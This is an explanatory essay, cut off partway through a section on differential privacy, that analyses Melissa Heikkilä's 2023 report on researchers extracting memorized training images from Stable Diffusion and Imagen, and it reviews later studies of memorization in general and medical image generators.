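# Melissa Heikkilä on training-data extraction and memorization in diffusion models

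## What Heikkilä reported in February 2023

Melissa Heikkilä's news article *AI models spit out photos of real people and copyrighted images*, published by MIT Technology Review on 3 February 2023, describes an experiment on Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, two AI systems that turn written descriptions into pictures. Such systems learn from training data, a very large set of captioned images that come mostly from the web. Researchers typed in some of those captions, and the systems occasionally produced a near-copy of the original image. This is called memorization, which means that a model has retained a particular training image and can generate it again. Heikkilä concluded that the finding threatened people's privacy and could help artists who were suing AI companies.

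Nicholas Carlini of Google, Milad Nasr, Jamie Hayes and colleagues had announced the result four days before her article in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), a preprint (a paper released before peer review). Carlini led the group and shares first authorship with Nasr and Hayes. The result was news because many people in the field had assumed the opposite. Imagen's developers had written that they did not find overfitting, a model's tendency to fit its training examples too closely, to be a problem. Other researchers had even proposed using such generators to protect privacy by producing synthetic pictures to share in place of real ones.

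In February 2023, Heikkilä was a senior reporter at MIT Technology Review, covering artificial intelligence and how it is changing society, according to her staff biography there, *Melissa Heikkilä*. She had joined in May 2022 and later left to become AI correspondent at the Financial Times, as Talking Biz News reported in *Financial Times hires Heikkilä as AI correspondent*. SXSW London's speaker page, *Melissa Heikkilä* (2025), lists her in that post.

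Heikkilä was already familiar with Stable Diffusion's training data. In December 2022 she had tried Lensa, an app that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into avatars, and 16 of her 100 avatars were topless. IAPP's *Popular AI avatar creator can produce nonconsensual explicit images of users* (2022) also covered the story. She traced the problem to LAION-5B, the public dataset of web images used to train the model. She also mentioned in passing that Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, had begun removing frequently repeated images because repetition strengthens what the model learns from them. Repetition also turned out to matter a great deal for memorization.

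### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion and Imagen are diffusion models. They learn to remove noise from pictures, then make new pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps.

To a computer a picture is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel. Call the list *x*. During training, the program picks a step *t* at random out of *T* steps (1,000 in the small models that Nasr and colleagues trained for themselves), draws a random number for every entry in the list, and blends the picture with this noise, *ε*:

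$$x' = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The factor $a_t$ falls from 1 at the start, where *x′* is the clean picture, to 0 at step *T*, where *x′* is only noise. The model takes in *x′* and *t* and outputs an estimate of *ε*. Training then adjusts the model weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and a company distributes them when it releases one. This process repeats many millions of times, each time with another image, step and draw of noise.

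Generation reverses this process. The program starts with fresh noise, uses the model to estimate the noise in it, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats until a picture is left. Before this begins, a separate language component turns the user's prompt into numbers. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model receives these numbers at every denoising step, and they guide the noise toward a picture that matches the prompt, such as a horse on the moon, rather than an arbitrary one.

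Heikkilä's account of this was wrong on one point and misleading on another. She wrote that the technology works by "changing one pixel at a time" until only random pixels remain. Noise is added to the whole image at every step, as the formula shows and *Spherical Dense Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2025) also explains. (Stable Diffusion adds it to a compressed version of the picture, but again to all of it.) She then wrote that the model reverses the process to make "the pixelated mess into a new image," which a reader would probably take to mean that the scrambled training picture goes back in and comes out altered. Training pictures are scrambled only during training, and generation starts from noise that never had a picture in it.

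The pixel slip is harmless, but the second slip obscures what is strange about the result. In the preprint's opening example, Stable Diffusion almost perfectly reproduced a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, from her name. The only inputs were the name and some random noise, neither of which contained the portrait, so whatever allowed the model to redraw it must be in the weights. Heikkilä's phrase "the model's database" also obscures this, since a released model doesn't include a database of pictures. The weights couldn't hold one either. The version of Stable Diffusion in the experiment had 890 million weights and 160 million training images, or fewer than six numbers per image, while a single picture at the size the team generated takes 786,432. Most of the training images therefore can't be stored in any recoverable form, though a few evidently are.

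### Heikkilä's claims and her sources' claims

Heikkilä talked to Eric Wallace, then a PhD student at UC Berkeley, and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich, two of the preprint's nine authors. She also talked to two outsiders: Ryan Webster, a PhD student at the University of Caen Normandy who had studied privacy in other image generators, and Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine. She quoted no lawyers or artists. OpenAI, Google and Stability AI did not respond to her.

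Heikkilä opens the article by writing that image generators can produce identifiable photos of real people, "potentially threatening their privacy." She then writes, without a hedge, that the systems can regurgitate "exact copies of medical images and copyrighted work by artists." Nasr and colleagues list no medical images among those they recovered, and Wallace's comments in the article don't support that part of her claim either. He spoke about future uses, saying that people are tempted to apply these generators to sensitive data, and called the work "definitely a cautionary tale" against doing so without extreme safeguards. His group hoped to raise the alarm before hospitals and similar institutions adopted the technology. Heikkilä's later remark that the finding could matter to health care startups is much closer to what he told her.

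Heikkilä cited no source on copyright. She wrote in the sub-headline, the opening paragraph and a later paragraph that the finding "could strengthen" the artists' position, but her argument for this is a single conditional sentence. If artists can prove that Stable Diffusion copied their work without permission, she wrote, the company "might have to compensate them." The emphasis reflects the timing, since a group of artists, including Sarah Andersen, and the photo agency Getty Images had both sued Stability AI only weeks before. But in Heikkilä's summary, the plaintiffs objected that the company had unlawfully scraped and processed their pictures, while the experiment examined the images the model produces. She did not explain how the finding would support their complaint, and the connection is not obvious.

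Heikkilä's magazine, MIT Technology Review, had been covering the dispute over AI-generated art for months. *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022) reported that the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator, had appeared in some 93,000 Stable Diffusion prompts, against roughly 2,000 for Picasso. It also quoted a lawyer, Gill Dennis of Pinsent Masons, who thought that scraping images without consent to train an AI tool could infringe copyright in the UK. Stability AI then offered to leave out the work of artists who asked. In *Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion* (2022), the illustrator Karla Ortiz objected that this left every other artist in the world opted in by default. None of these complaints depended on the model reproducing a particular picture; Rutkowski, for example, objected to imitations of his style,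 which an experiment on near-copies does not test.

The copyright concern Heikkilä reported came from the research itself. Nasr and colleagues name copyright as a risk alongside privacy, and they checked the licenses of the images they recovered. It was a secondary concern for at least one of them, though. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he does this research from a privacy and security angle, and that he worries when lawyers cite it as evidence both that models violate copyright and that they do not.

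Webster said this was the first time researchers had proved that these models memorize training images. That is a bit strong, since a team from the University of Maryland and New York University had also found Stable Diffusion copying from its training data, according to *Image-generating AI Can Copy and Paste from Training Data, Raising IP Concerns*, a notice from TRAILS, a research institute based at Maryland. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that work but say the other team mostly measured resemblance of content and style, while they counted only near-identical pictures and searched for them as an attacker would. It would have been safer for Webster to say that they were the first to extract near-copies deliberately.

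Singh told Heikkilä that the findings were timely, and that being able to work out whether a model has copied images, and how much, would be valuable in the long run. Anyone can inspect Stable Diffusion, whereas Imagen was closed and Google gave the researchers access. Singh argued that companies should give researchers the same kind of access to other systems, such as ChatGPT. Imagen is a weaker example of outside scrutiny than it sounds, because six of the nine authors worked for Google or its sister company DeepMind. Google also kept Imagen's training data private, so the team could not print the copies next to the originals and outsiders could not check the result.

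The caveats come near the end. Tramèr told Heikkilä that the recovered images had either appeared many times in the training data or were highly unusual compared with the rest. There is much less evidence for the second group, which has only three images, all from Imagen. He added that people who look unusual or have unusual names are at higher risk. Heikkilä then gave the rate, from Webster, that "just one in a million images were copies." Tramèr, who had the last word, cautioned against taking comfort from that number, saying, "The fact that they're bigger than zero is what matters."

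### How other outlets told it

Ars Technica covered the preprint on 1 February and was the most skeptical. Its report, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *Stable Diffusion 'Memorizes' Some Images, Sparking Privacy Concerns*, referred to "a small percentage of training images" and cautioned that the results were "not as clear-cut as they may first appear." The researchers had generated 175 million pictures to find about a hundred copies, and they had needed to know the captions beforehand. Ars Technica put the rate at roughly 0.03% and concluded that any memorization was small, rare and hard to trigger by accident, partly because the model, at about two gigabytes, was much smaller than its training set. That is a sound reason to think most pictures are safe, but it doesn't help people whose portraits are among the exceptions.

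The headline of Gizmodo's *Researchers Prove AI Art Generators Can Simply Copy Existing Images* sounds alarming, but the line beneath it includes the words "though rarely," and the text gives the 0.03% figure twice. Gizmodo had interviewed Wallace and co-author Vikash Sehwag of Princeton, and reported Wallace's warning that larger models might well memorize more. It wrongly said that GANs, the older type of image generator that diffusion models replaced, "do not have the same problem." Nasr and colleagues had found that GANs also leak training data, though less than half as much as diffusion models.

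Vice's *AI Spits Out Exact Copies of Training Images, Real People, Logos* gave no rate. It led with the copying and with artists whose work companies had taken for free. The only comment on quantity came from Wallace, who called the published number an undercount because the team had counted only near-exact matches. Two of Vice's figures mislead. It reported "over a thousand" extracted examples, a total given in the preprint's abstract, but the great majority came from small test models that the researchers had trained themselves. Heikkilä's "over 100" is the right number for the systems people used. Vice also reported that 35% of the training images were under an explicit copyright notice, but Nasr and colleagues had measured that share among the extracted images.

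So Ars Technica and Gizmodo put the low rate up front, Heikkilä kept it for her closing paragraphs, and Vice left it out. Anyone who read more than one of them would also have met two very different rates, since 0.03% is three hundred times one in a million. The gap is mostly a matter of what one divides by. Ars Technica divided the 109 copies from Stable Diffusion by the 350,000 captions that the team had tried, all of them attached to heavily repeated images. Heikkilä did not print the basis of Webster's figure, but 109 out of 160 million training images comes to a little under one in a million, so that is probably what he meant. (Nasr and colleagues use the phrase "one in a million" themselves, but for how small a share of the training data even a much-repeated picture takes up.)

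## What counts as memorization, and how the copies were found

Both of those rates depend on what counts as a copy. In MIT Technology Review, Heikkilä wrote of "exact copies," but image generators hardly ever reproduce a picture pixel for pixel, so Nasr and colleagues had to decide how close was close enough. They measured the distance between two pictures, *a* and *b*, like this:

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

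Here *d* is the number of entries in each picture's list of numbers, and every entry runs from 0 to 1. Two identical pictures are 0 apart, and an all-black picture is 1 away from an all-white one. The team counted a training image as extracted if an efficient procedure could get a picture within 0.15 of it out of the model without receiving the image itself. The procedure may use the caption, but if it were given the image, it could pass the test by returning it.

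The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz easily counts as memorized. The generated version is 0.031 away from the original, while saving a picture as a JPEG at quality level 50 shifts it by 0.02 on average. The prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama" produced an entirely recognizable Obama, but even the four closest training images were more than 0.3 away. The model had presumably learned his face from many photos and generated a new picture. Nasr and colleagues don't call this memorization, though they note that such a picture could still harm someone's privacy. Imitating an artist's style doesn't count either.

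The exact cutoff is a judgment call, but a later experiment suggests that stored pictures and mere likenesses behave differently. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) partly covered a picture with noise, let Stable Diffusion remove the noise, and repeated this thousands of times. With Lotz's name as the prompt, all five runs settled on the portrait. When they removed the prompt, four of the five stayed on the portrait for all 1,000 further cycles. The prompt "Abbey Road album cover" produced a recognizable image, but its details kept changing and it never became the actual cover. Without the prompt, it dissolved within a few cycles. These are only a few examples, but they fit the distinction between Lotz and Obama well.

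Membership inference is a weaker result than extraction. It tests whether a model trained on an image the tester already has. Diffusion models usually estimate the noise more accurately on images they trained on, so a low error suggests that the image was in the training set. Nasr and colleagues improved the test by comparing the error with those of other models, some trained on the image and some not. On small test models, this identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. They could extract only about 2.5% of the images from such models, so some training images can be detected even when they can't be extracted.

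### How the team searched Stable Diffusion

The team began with repeated images, since earlier work had found these far more likely to be memorized. Comparing all 160 million training images pixel by pixel would have taken too long, so they used CLIP, a model that condenses a picture into 512 numbers that reflect its content, and looked for images with nearly the same numbers. This gave them the 350,000 most-duplicated images. They fed each image's caption to Stable Diffusion 500 times, with fresh random noise each time, generating 175 million pictures. They used fewer, larger denoising steps, which made generation about ten times faster but lowered image quality.

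The team then had to pick out the copies. Normally the same caption with different noise gives a different picture, so if the same picture keeps coming back, the model has probably memorized it. Wallace described the method on Twitter as "flagging cases where many of the generations are the same," in a post reproduced in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Can Exactly Replicate Copyrighted Photos* (2023). The team flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures nearly matched one another. They chose the threshold of 10 by hand to limit false alarms. The ordinary distance measure didn't work well, because pictures with the same gray background scored as similar whatever was in front of it. So they cut each picture into 16 tiles and used the distance between the worst-matching pair of tiles.

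Heikkilä leaves this step out. She wrote that the researchers generated pictures and then analyzed whether any matched the originals, but they made that comparison only to check their results. The search used captions, not the training images, so an attacker who had the captions could have run it too.

The check confirmed 94 images at a distance of 0.15 or less. The team also inspected the 1,000 highest-ranked candidates by eye and found 13 more near-copies that the distance rule had missed. The total is therefore 107, but the preprint by Nasr and colleagues gives 109. The version published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2023 gives the correct total. By then the wrong one had spread, and Carlini still used it in 2025. The error makes no practical difference to the rates. The method was also precise enough to pick out 50 memorized images without a false alarm.

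Photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject made up 58% of the extracted images. Products for sale made up 17% and logos or posters 14%. All other art and graphics made up about 11%, or roughly a dozen images, which is a small share for a finding that Heikkilä presented as help for artists. Most of the copied images also had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. However, the team had searched for repeated images, so this result can't show how often a model memorizes an image that appears only once or twice in its training data.

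### Imagen and the small models

For Imagen, the team tried only the 1,000 most-duplicated images, again generating 500 pictures per caption, and extracted 23 of them, or 2.3%, compared with 0.03% for Stable Diffusion. Nasr and colleagues took the difference as a sign that memorization depends heavily on a model's size and training. Imagen had 2 billion weights, more than twice as many as Stable Diffusion, and had trained for longer on a smaller dataset.

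That may be right, but these two numbers aren't enough to establish it. The Imagen test covered only the 1,000 most duplicated images, while the Stable Diffusion test covered the top 350,000. A fair comparison would need Stable Diffusion's rate on its own top 1,000. If all 107 copies had come from those 1,000, the rate would be about 11%, far above Imagen's. A separate search among outliers is better evidence that Imagen memorized more, though it found only three images.

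The "over a thousand" figure in Vice comes from small test models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 50,000 tiny pictures. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models, each on a random half of the collection, and generated about a million pictures in all. These models take no captions, so the team compared every output directly with the training images. They said they did this to find out whether the models memorized at all, and that it was not a realistic attack.

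A fixed threshold failed in this test because, even at 0.05, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which look alike anyway. The team therefore compared each output's distance to its nearest training image with its average distance to its 50 nearest training images. One output was 0.06 from its nearest training image but didn't count as a copy, because many other blue skies were about as close. Another was 0.07 from its nearest image and did count, because almost all the others were more than 0.2 away. With this rule, the team found 1,280 different training images that had been copied. That number is sound, but adding it to the other two gives a total that doesn't describe any actual image generator.

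Copying is also much more common when the training set is small. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained their own small models on different amounts of CIFAR-10 and generated 500 pictures with each. With 100 training images, 483 of the pictures were copies. With 500 training images, 103 were copies, and with all 50,000, none were. A sample of 500 is too small to catch rare copies, so this last result doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 1,280.

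### How rare the copies were

| What was counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 107 Stable Diffusion images | 160 million training images | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 107 Stable Diffusion images | 175 million generated pictures | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 107 Stable Diffusion images | 350,000 captions tried | 1 in 3,300 |
| 23 Imagen images | 1,000 captions tried | 1 in 43 |
| 1,280 CIFAR-10 images | 50,000 training images | 1 in 39 |

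The first two rows, both close to Webster's "one in a million," are not good measures of how readily the model copies. The team tried only about 0.2% of the training images, so dividing by the whole training set treats all the untried images as safe. Dividing by the number of generated pictures counts each copied image once, although it must have come up at least ten times for the team to notice it. That means there were at least 1,070 copies among the 175 million pictures, or about one in 160,000. If all 500 pictures for each of those captions had been copies, the rate would be one in 3,300.

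The third row is the most useful because it gives the share of images the team extracted out of those it tried to extract. Carlini defended this denominator in 2025, when he objected to a court filing that had used 175 million. (With the mistaken 109, the rate is one in 3,200.) Webster came to use it too. In his own paper, three months after talking to Heikkilä, he described the result as roughly 100 images out of 350,000 attempted prompts.

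All the counts are minimums. The team might have found more copies with more attempts per caption, better image quality or a looser definition, and they missed images that recurred fewer than ten times. Carlini stresses that his group wanted a number nobody could dispute, so they accepted that they would miss some copies. The rate of one in 3,300 applies to the images the team picked as most likely to be memorized, and the rate for other training images is almost certainly lower.

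### Whether this was the first proof

*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, a December 2022 study by Somepalli, Singla and colleagues from Maryland and New York, challenges Webster's "first" more strongly than Nasr and colleagues allowed. The team generated a picture from each of 9,000 random captions in Stable Diffusion's training data and searched 12 million training images for matches. About 170 of the pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 on a copy-detection measure, and the team saw a significant amount of copying among them. Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt, for example, produced a particular sofa from the training data about 20% of the time.

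Somepalli and colleagues counted a picture as copied if it contained an object or background that appears identically in a training image, apart from minor variations. They explicitly excluded style as too subjective, though they showed a few examples of it, so Nasr and colleagues' summary of the work was not quite fair. Even with random captions, Somepalli and colleagues' rate is about 60 times higher than one in 3,300, largely because they counted partial copies. The true rate is probably higher still, because they searched less than 0.6% of the training data.

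Sharma and Martiniani later provided independent support. When they repeatedly added and removed noise without a prompt, Stable Diffusion produced images of two furnished rooms that Somepalli and colleagues had already traced to duplicated training images. Nasr and colleagues added a strict numerical test for whole pictures and a way to find near-copies without the originals.

### What later searches found

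*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) introduced a search that needs much less computation than the original. Webster noticed that a memorized caption often produces its picture after a single denoising step, when other captions still give only a blur. He therefore scored the captions of the 2 million most-duplicated images by how strongly the model changed the noise in that one step, then checked the best candidates. He also found copies that the original search could easily miss, which he called templates. For example, a shop may publish one photograph of a room with dozens of carpet colors, and the model then reproduces the room but varies the carpet.

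Webster then tried prompts that had worked on the first version of Stable Diffusion on other image generators:

| Model | Exact copies | Template copies |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | 2 | 8 |

Webster writes that he found no exact copies in Stable Diffusion 2, although his table lists four. The comparison favors the newer models because he ran no separate search on DeepFloyd IF or Midjourney and tried only about 100 prompts on Midjourney, by hand. Still, the drop in exact copies is large. He attributed it to deduplication, which the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF had carried out before training. Templates survive deduplication because the pictures differ just enough to count as separate images. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) also links the rarity of exact copies in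 newer models to deduplication.

The way Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads short prompts may also cause copying. Every prompt must fill 77 slots, and the model fills the empty ones by repeating the marker for the end of the text. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, point out that this marker carries a summary of the whole caption, so the model receives the summary dozens of times. The model still drew much the same picture when they blanked out the entries for the words, but the copying mostly stopped when they masked part of the padding instead. Exact copying largely disappears in version 2.1, which uses a different text component that pads in another way. But Stable Diffusion 2 was also trained on deduplicated data, so it is hard to say how much each change helped.

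Researchers now know many more prompts that make the old model copy training images. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested their defense on 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 for version 2.0, and found that DeepFloyd IF still reproduced templates. Kim and No discarded many of the 500, some because they worked only with particular random noise, and added others from a newer benchmark to get 458 prompts that each consistently reproduce a single training image.

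Majhi and Bagchi make the more basic objection that a similarity threshold comes with no error rate. They compared suspected copies with control images that the model had not memorized, using pictures generated in the same way for both. Of 61 suspected images, 36 passed when they allowed an expected 5% of false positives, and 46 passed a version of the test that looks for occasional copying. Failing the test doesn't prove that an image was not copied, but the failures are a good reason to distrust lists based on a threshold alone. The count of 107 is safer in this respect because Nasr and colleagues also inspected those images by eye.

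Audits of ordinary outputs can look much more reassuring. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reports no credible copies from either Stable Diffusion or Latent Diffusion, a related model, and concludes that such models produce new images rather than regurgitating old ones. Its percentages suggest that the audit covered about 2,500 pictures from Latent Diffusion. If it covered a similar number from Stable Diffusion, even a rate of one whole-image copy in 3,300 would produce less than one copy on average. Finding none is therefore what one would expect from Nasr and colleagues' results, and it is little evidence about the rare exceptions. An MIT study reported in Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) also concerns typical pictures. It found that most pictures from models with large training sets can't be traced to particular training data.

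Much less is known about recent systems. Kim and No wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, another popular image generator, for memorization. Some newer generators don't use diffusion and instead build a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports that these leak far more about their training data than diffusion models do, and describes extracting training images from three of them. Newer models have therefore not eliminated the problem, even if deduplication has helped.

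### Access to the training data

Singh asked for access to models when speaking to Heikkilä, but this experiment depended at least as much on access to the training data. The team used the public LAION dataset to identify duplicated images, get their captions and confirm the copies. For Imagen, they needed Google's private data for the same steps. If OpenAI had let outsiders query its models, as Singh's argument might suggest, but not search its training data, they could have looked for suspicious repetition but would often have had no original to compare it with.

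Some researchers have partly worked around this. Webster could test Midjourney, whose training data is secret, because he already had prompts and originals from LAION. Sharma and Martiniani needed no captions and confirmed the copies they found in Stable Diffusion's output with a reverse image search of the web. Such a search works best for pictures that appear widely online, such as logos and product photos, and much less well for private photos.

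Checking outputs against the training images has become harder since 2023, even for Stable Diffusion. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MGE*, used membership inference to steer the denoising toward likely training images. They extracted hundreds of pictures from models trained on small collections but had little success with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They note that the full LAION-5B dataset is unavailable for checking. Majhi and Bagchi had a benchmark of 3,000 prompts known to trigger copies, but could retrieve only 61 of the original images.

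## The privacy argument

More than half of the images copied from Stable Diffusion were photographs of recognizable people, but the article's main privacy warning concerns data far more sensitive than web photos. The argument in MIT Technology Review, which rests mostly on Wallace's comments, runs roughly as follows:

1. Image generators can produce near-copies of some of their training images.
2. If those images include sensitive ones, such as medical scans, the near-copies could include them too.
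3. So training a generator on medical or other private data is unsafe without strong safeguards.

The experiment establishes the first statement. The rest is an inference from public web images to private ones, and there are several ways to challenge it.

One objection is that the copied photos were already public. Nasr and colleagues agree that their work exposed nothing new. They printed only pictures of public figures who had chosen to put them online, and wrote that nobody seemed to have suffered immediate harm. But a picture can be online by mistake, and deleting it from the web doesn't delete it from the weights of a model that has memorized it. The objection also doesn't apply to hospital records that were never public.

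The researchers also knew the captions, which someone attacking a hospital's model might not. Nasr and colleagues made this assumption to study the worst case. But a rough guess at the caption can be enough. The caption on Lotz's portrait was "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz," and her name alone produced the picture. The small CIFAR-10 models took no captions and still produced copies.

An attacker might also already have part of an image. The team covered the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images, had a model fill in each one 5,000 times, and used membership inference to pick the ten best attempts. These were much closer to the original when the model had trained on that image. The attack doesn't need a caption, but it isn't easy, because ranking the attempts required a second model that had not trained on the image.

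The most serious objection is that most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, and a hospital is unlikely to have the same scan a hundred times. However, duplication matters largely because the model trains on the picture more often, and training on a small dataset thousands of times can have the same effect. The objection is therefore much stronger for a huge, varied collection than for a few hundred scans.

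Tramèr's reply to all talk of low rates is that any number above zero matters. This is a good answer to people who assumed that generated pictures are private simply because they are new, since a single copy refutes that assumption. Companies were already selling tools based on it. Carlini makes a similar point about his earlier work on the language model GPT-2. Once his group had shown that it could violate the privacy of some of GPT-2's training data, it stopped looking for more examples because they would have added little.

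Taken literally, though, "above zero" is too low a threshold. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* that even a perfect model would have some chance of producing a copy of any patient's scan, and would eventually produce all of them if it ran forever. A hospital deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often this happens. Tramèr's point gives the hospital a reason to measure that rate, but no way to judge whether it is acceptable.

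### Medical images

Heikkilä's mistaken opening claim about copies of medical images may come from two remarks in the preprint. Nasr and colleagues say that LAION contains unintentionally released medical images of several patients, and they warn that a future model trained on medical data would probably leak that data.

Researchers tested medical generators soon afterwards. Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis*, found memorization in models trained on heart CT and knee MRI scans. The larger 2024 study by Dar's group added brain MRI and X-rays. They trained a separate model on each collection, generated as many images as there were training images, and looked for copies. The models took no prompts, and nobody was trying to attack them. These are the results for the type of model that produced the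 best images overall:

| Training data | Number of scans | Training scans memorized | Generated images that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT (small 3D sections) | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

Dar and colleagues report that, on average across all their diffusion models, 37.2% of training scans were memorized and 68.7% of generated images were copies. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025), the version published in Nature Biomedical Engineering, gives the same figures.

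These rates are not comparable with the one in 3,300 for Stable Diffusion, because Dar and colleagues used a looser definition of a copy. They trained a second network to recognize the same scan even after rotation, flipping or a change in contrast. They set the threshold for a match so that only 5% of training scans had a match among real scans from outside the training set. As a check, they looked for "copies" of scans that the generator had not been trained on. The method wrongly flagged 2.2% of the brain scans and 5.9% of the X-rays, far below the rates in the table.

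Radiologists then graded a sample of the copies. Of 25 heart CT copies, one radiologist called 16 exact apart from changes such as rotation or contrast, and the other called 22 exact. Of 50 X-ray copies, they called only 6 and 13 exact, and judged most of the rest to be copies with small structural differences, such as missing blood vessels. These differences may not protect the patient. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that identified people from their brain anatomy with 100% accuracy. A scan without a name can therefore still identify a patient, at least to someone who has another scan of that patient.

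When Dar and colleagues increased the dataset from 5,000 X-rays to 20,000, while keeping the number of passes over the data the same, the share memorized fell from about 54% to 17.7%, but the number memorized rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. A larger dataset therefore lowers the risk for each patient but may expose more patients in total.

*Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Verma, Dileep and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 account by Bonnaire and colleagues that helps explain this. In that account, a model in training first starts to produce good new pictures and later starts to reproduce training images. The time before copying starts grows in proportion to the number of training images, so ten times as many images would delay it about tenfold. The model learns broad patterns that many images share before it learns the details that single out one image, and those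 details take longer to learn when there are more images. A developer can therefore stop training after the model produces good new pictures but before it starts copying, and a large dataset leaves more time to do so.

Stopping early is still risky, however, because a model can memorize far more than its ordinary output shows. Verma and colleagues took small models that had reached the first milestone but not the second, and repeatedly added noise to their pictures and removed it. In one model trained on celebrity portraits, only 0.1% of ordinary outputs were copies, but after 500 cycles more than 30% were.

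Wallace's warning therefore holds up well for generators trained on small medical collections, and considerably better than Heikkilä's opening claim.

### Are unusual people at higher risk?

In 2023 there was little direct evidence for Tramèr's view that an unusual face or name raises the risk. Nasr and colleagues used CLIP to measure how far each training image was from its 1,000 nearest neighbors, then tried to extract the most isolated ones. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, and each of the three appeared only once in its training data, so a model can memorize a picture without duplicates. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. The team reported no matching test on ordinary, unrepeated images, so these results can't show that outliers are at higher risk. The test also measured how unusual the pictures were, not the names.

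The small CIFAR-10 models offer somewhat better support. The images easiest to detect by membership inference all looked very different from the rest of the dataset. A diffusion model and a GAN also memorized 244 of the same images, when about ten would be expected by chance. Some images seem more exposed than others, whichever kind of model trains on them.

In May 2026, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. They trained a model on 10,000 celebrity portraits and generated 50,000 pictures at each of several points during training, noting when each portrait first appeared. Portraits with common combinations of features, taken from a list of 40 labels such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick," appeared earlier than those with rare combinations. A month later, in *Local Coverage Governs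 Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Merger and Goldt found that isolated images are memorized more. For example, portraits with hats were memorized more than portraits without.

The definition of rarity probably explains more of the disagreement between the two teams than the difference in what they measured. Merger and Goldt defined rarity by pixel distance, so a portrait with very common features could still count as isolated because of an odd background. One team measured how early copying happens and the other how much of it there is, but that difference isn't enough to reconcile the results, since a model that copies unusual portraits later should have copied fewer of them whenever training stops.

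The two teams also counted copies differently. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded whether a portrait appeared at all among the 50,000 pictures. A model that mostly draws common-looking faces has more chances to reproduce a common-looking portrait. Merger and Goldt took only the outputs closest to a given training image and measured what share of them were copies. This is closer to Tramèr's concern, because an unusual name in a prompt could lead the model to reproduce one person's picture. Neither team used prompts, so his claim about names remains plausible but untested by this work.

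Evidence for unequal risk is stronger in medical AI, but it comes from membership inference. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) reported in Nature that attacks succeeded disproportionately often on underrepresented groups, whether grouped by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging method. Their seven datasets included 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Knolle and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to other attacks, such as extraction.

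Just knowing that someone's data was used to train a model can reveal sensitive information. In an Imperial College London article by Ntumba, the computer scientist Ben Glocker gives the example of a model that predicts how well a cancer treatment will work. Finding out that someone's data helped train it could reveal that the person has cancer. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) note in *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?* that image generators often learn rare diseases poorly. Patients with rare conditions may therefore get less in return for the privacy risk.

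### Safeguards

Deduplication is the simplest safeguard. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, retrained the model and again generated about a million pictures. The number of copied training images fell from 1,280 to 986, a 23% drop. They expected a larger effect on models like Stable Diffusion, where copying was more closely tied to repetition. Webster's later comparison of the two versions fits that expectation. But deduplication can't protect a picture that appears only once. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found memorization even in training data without repeats, and concluded that removing duplicates gives no meaningful privacy guarantee.

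Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. It limits how much any one image can affect the trained model. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in a single image, and let *M* be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. In the simplest version, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

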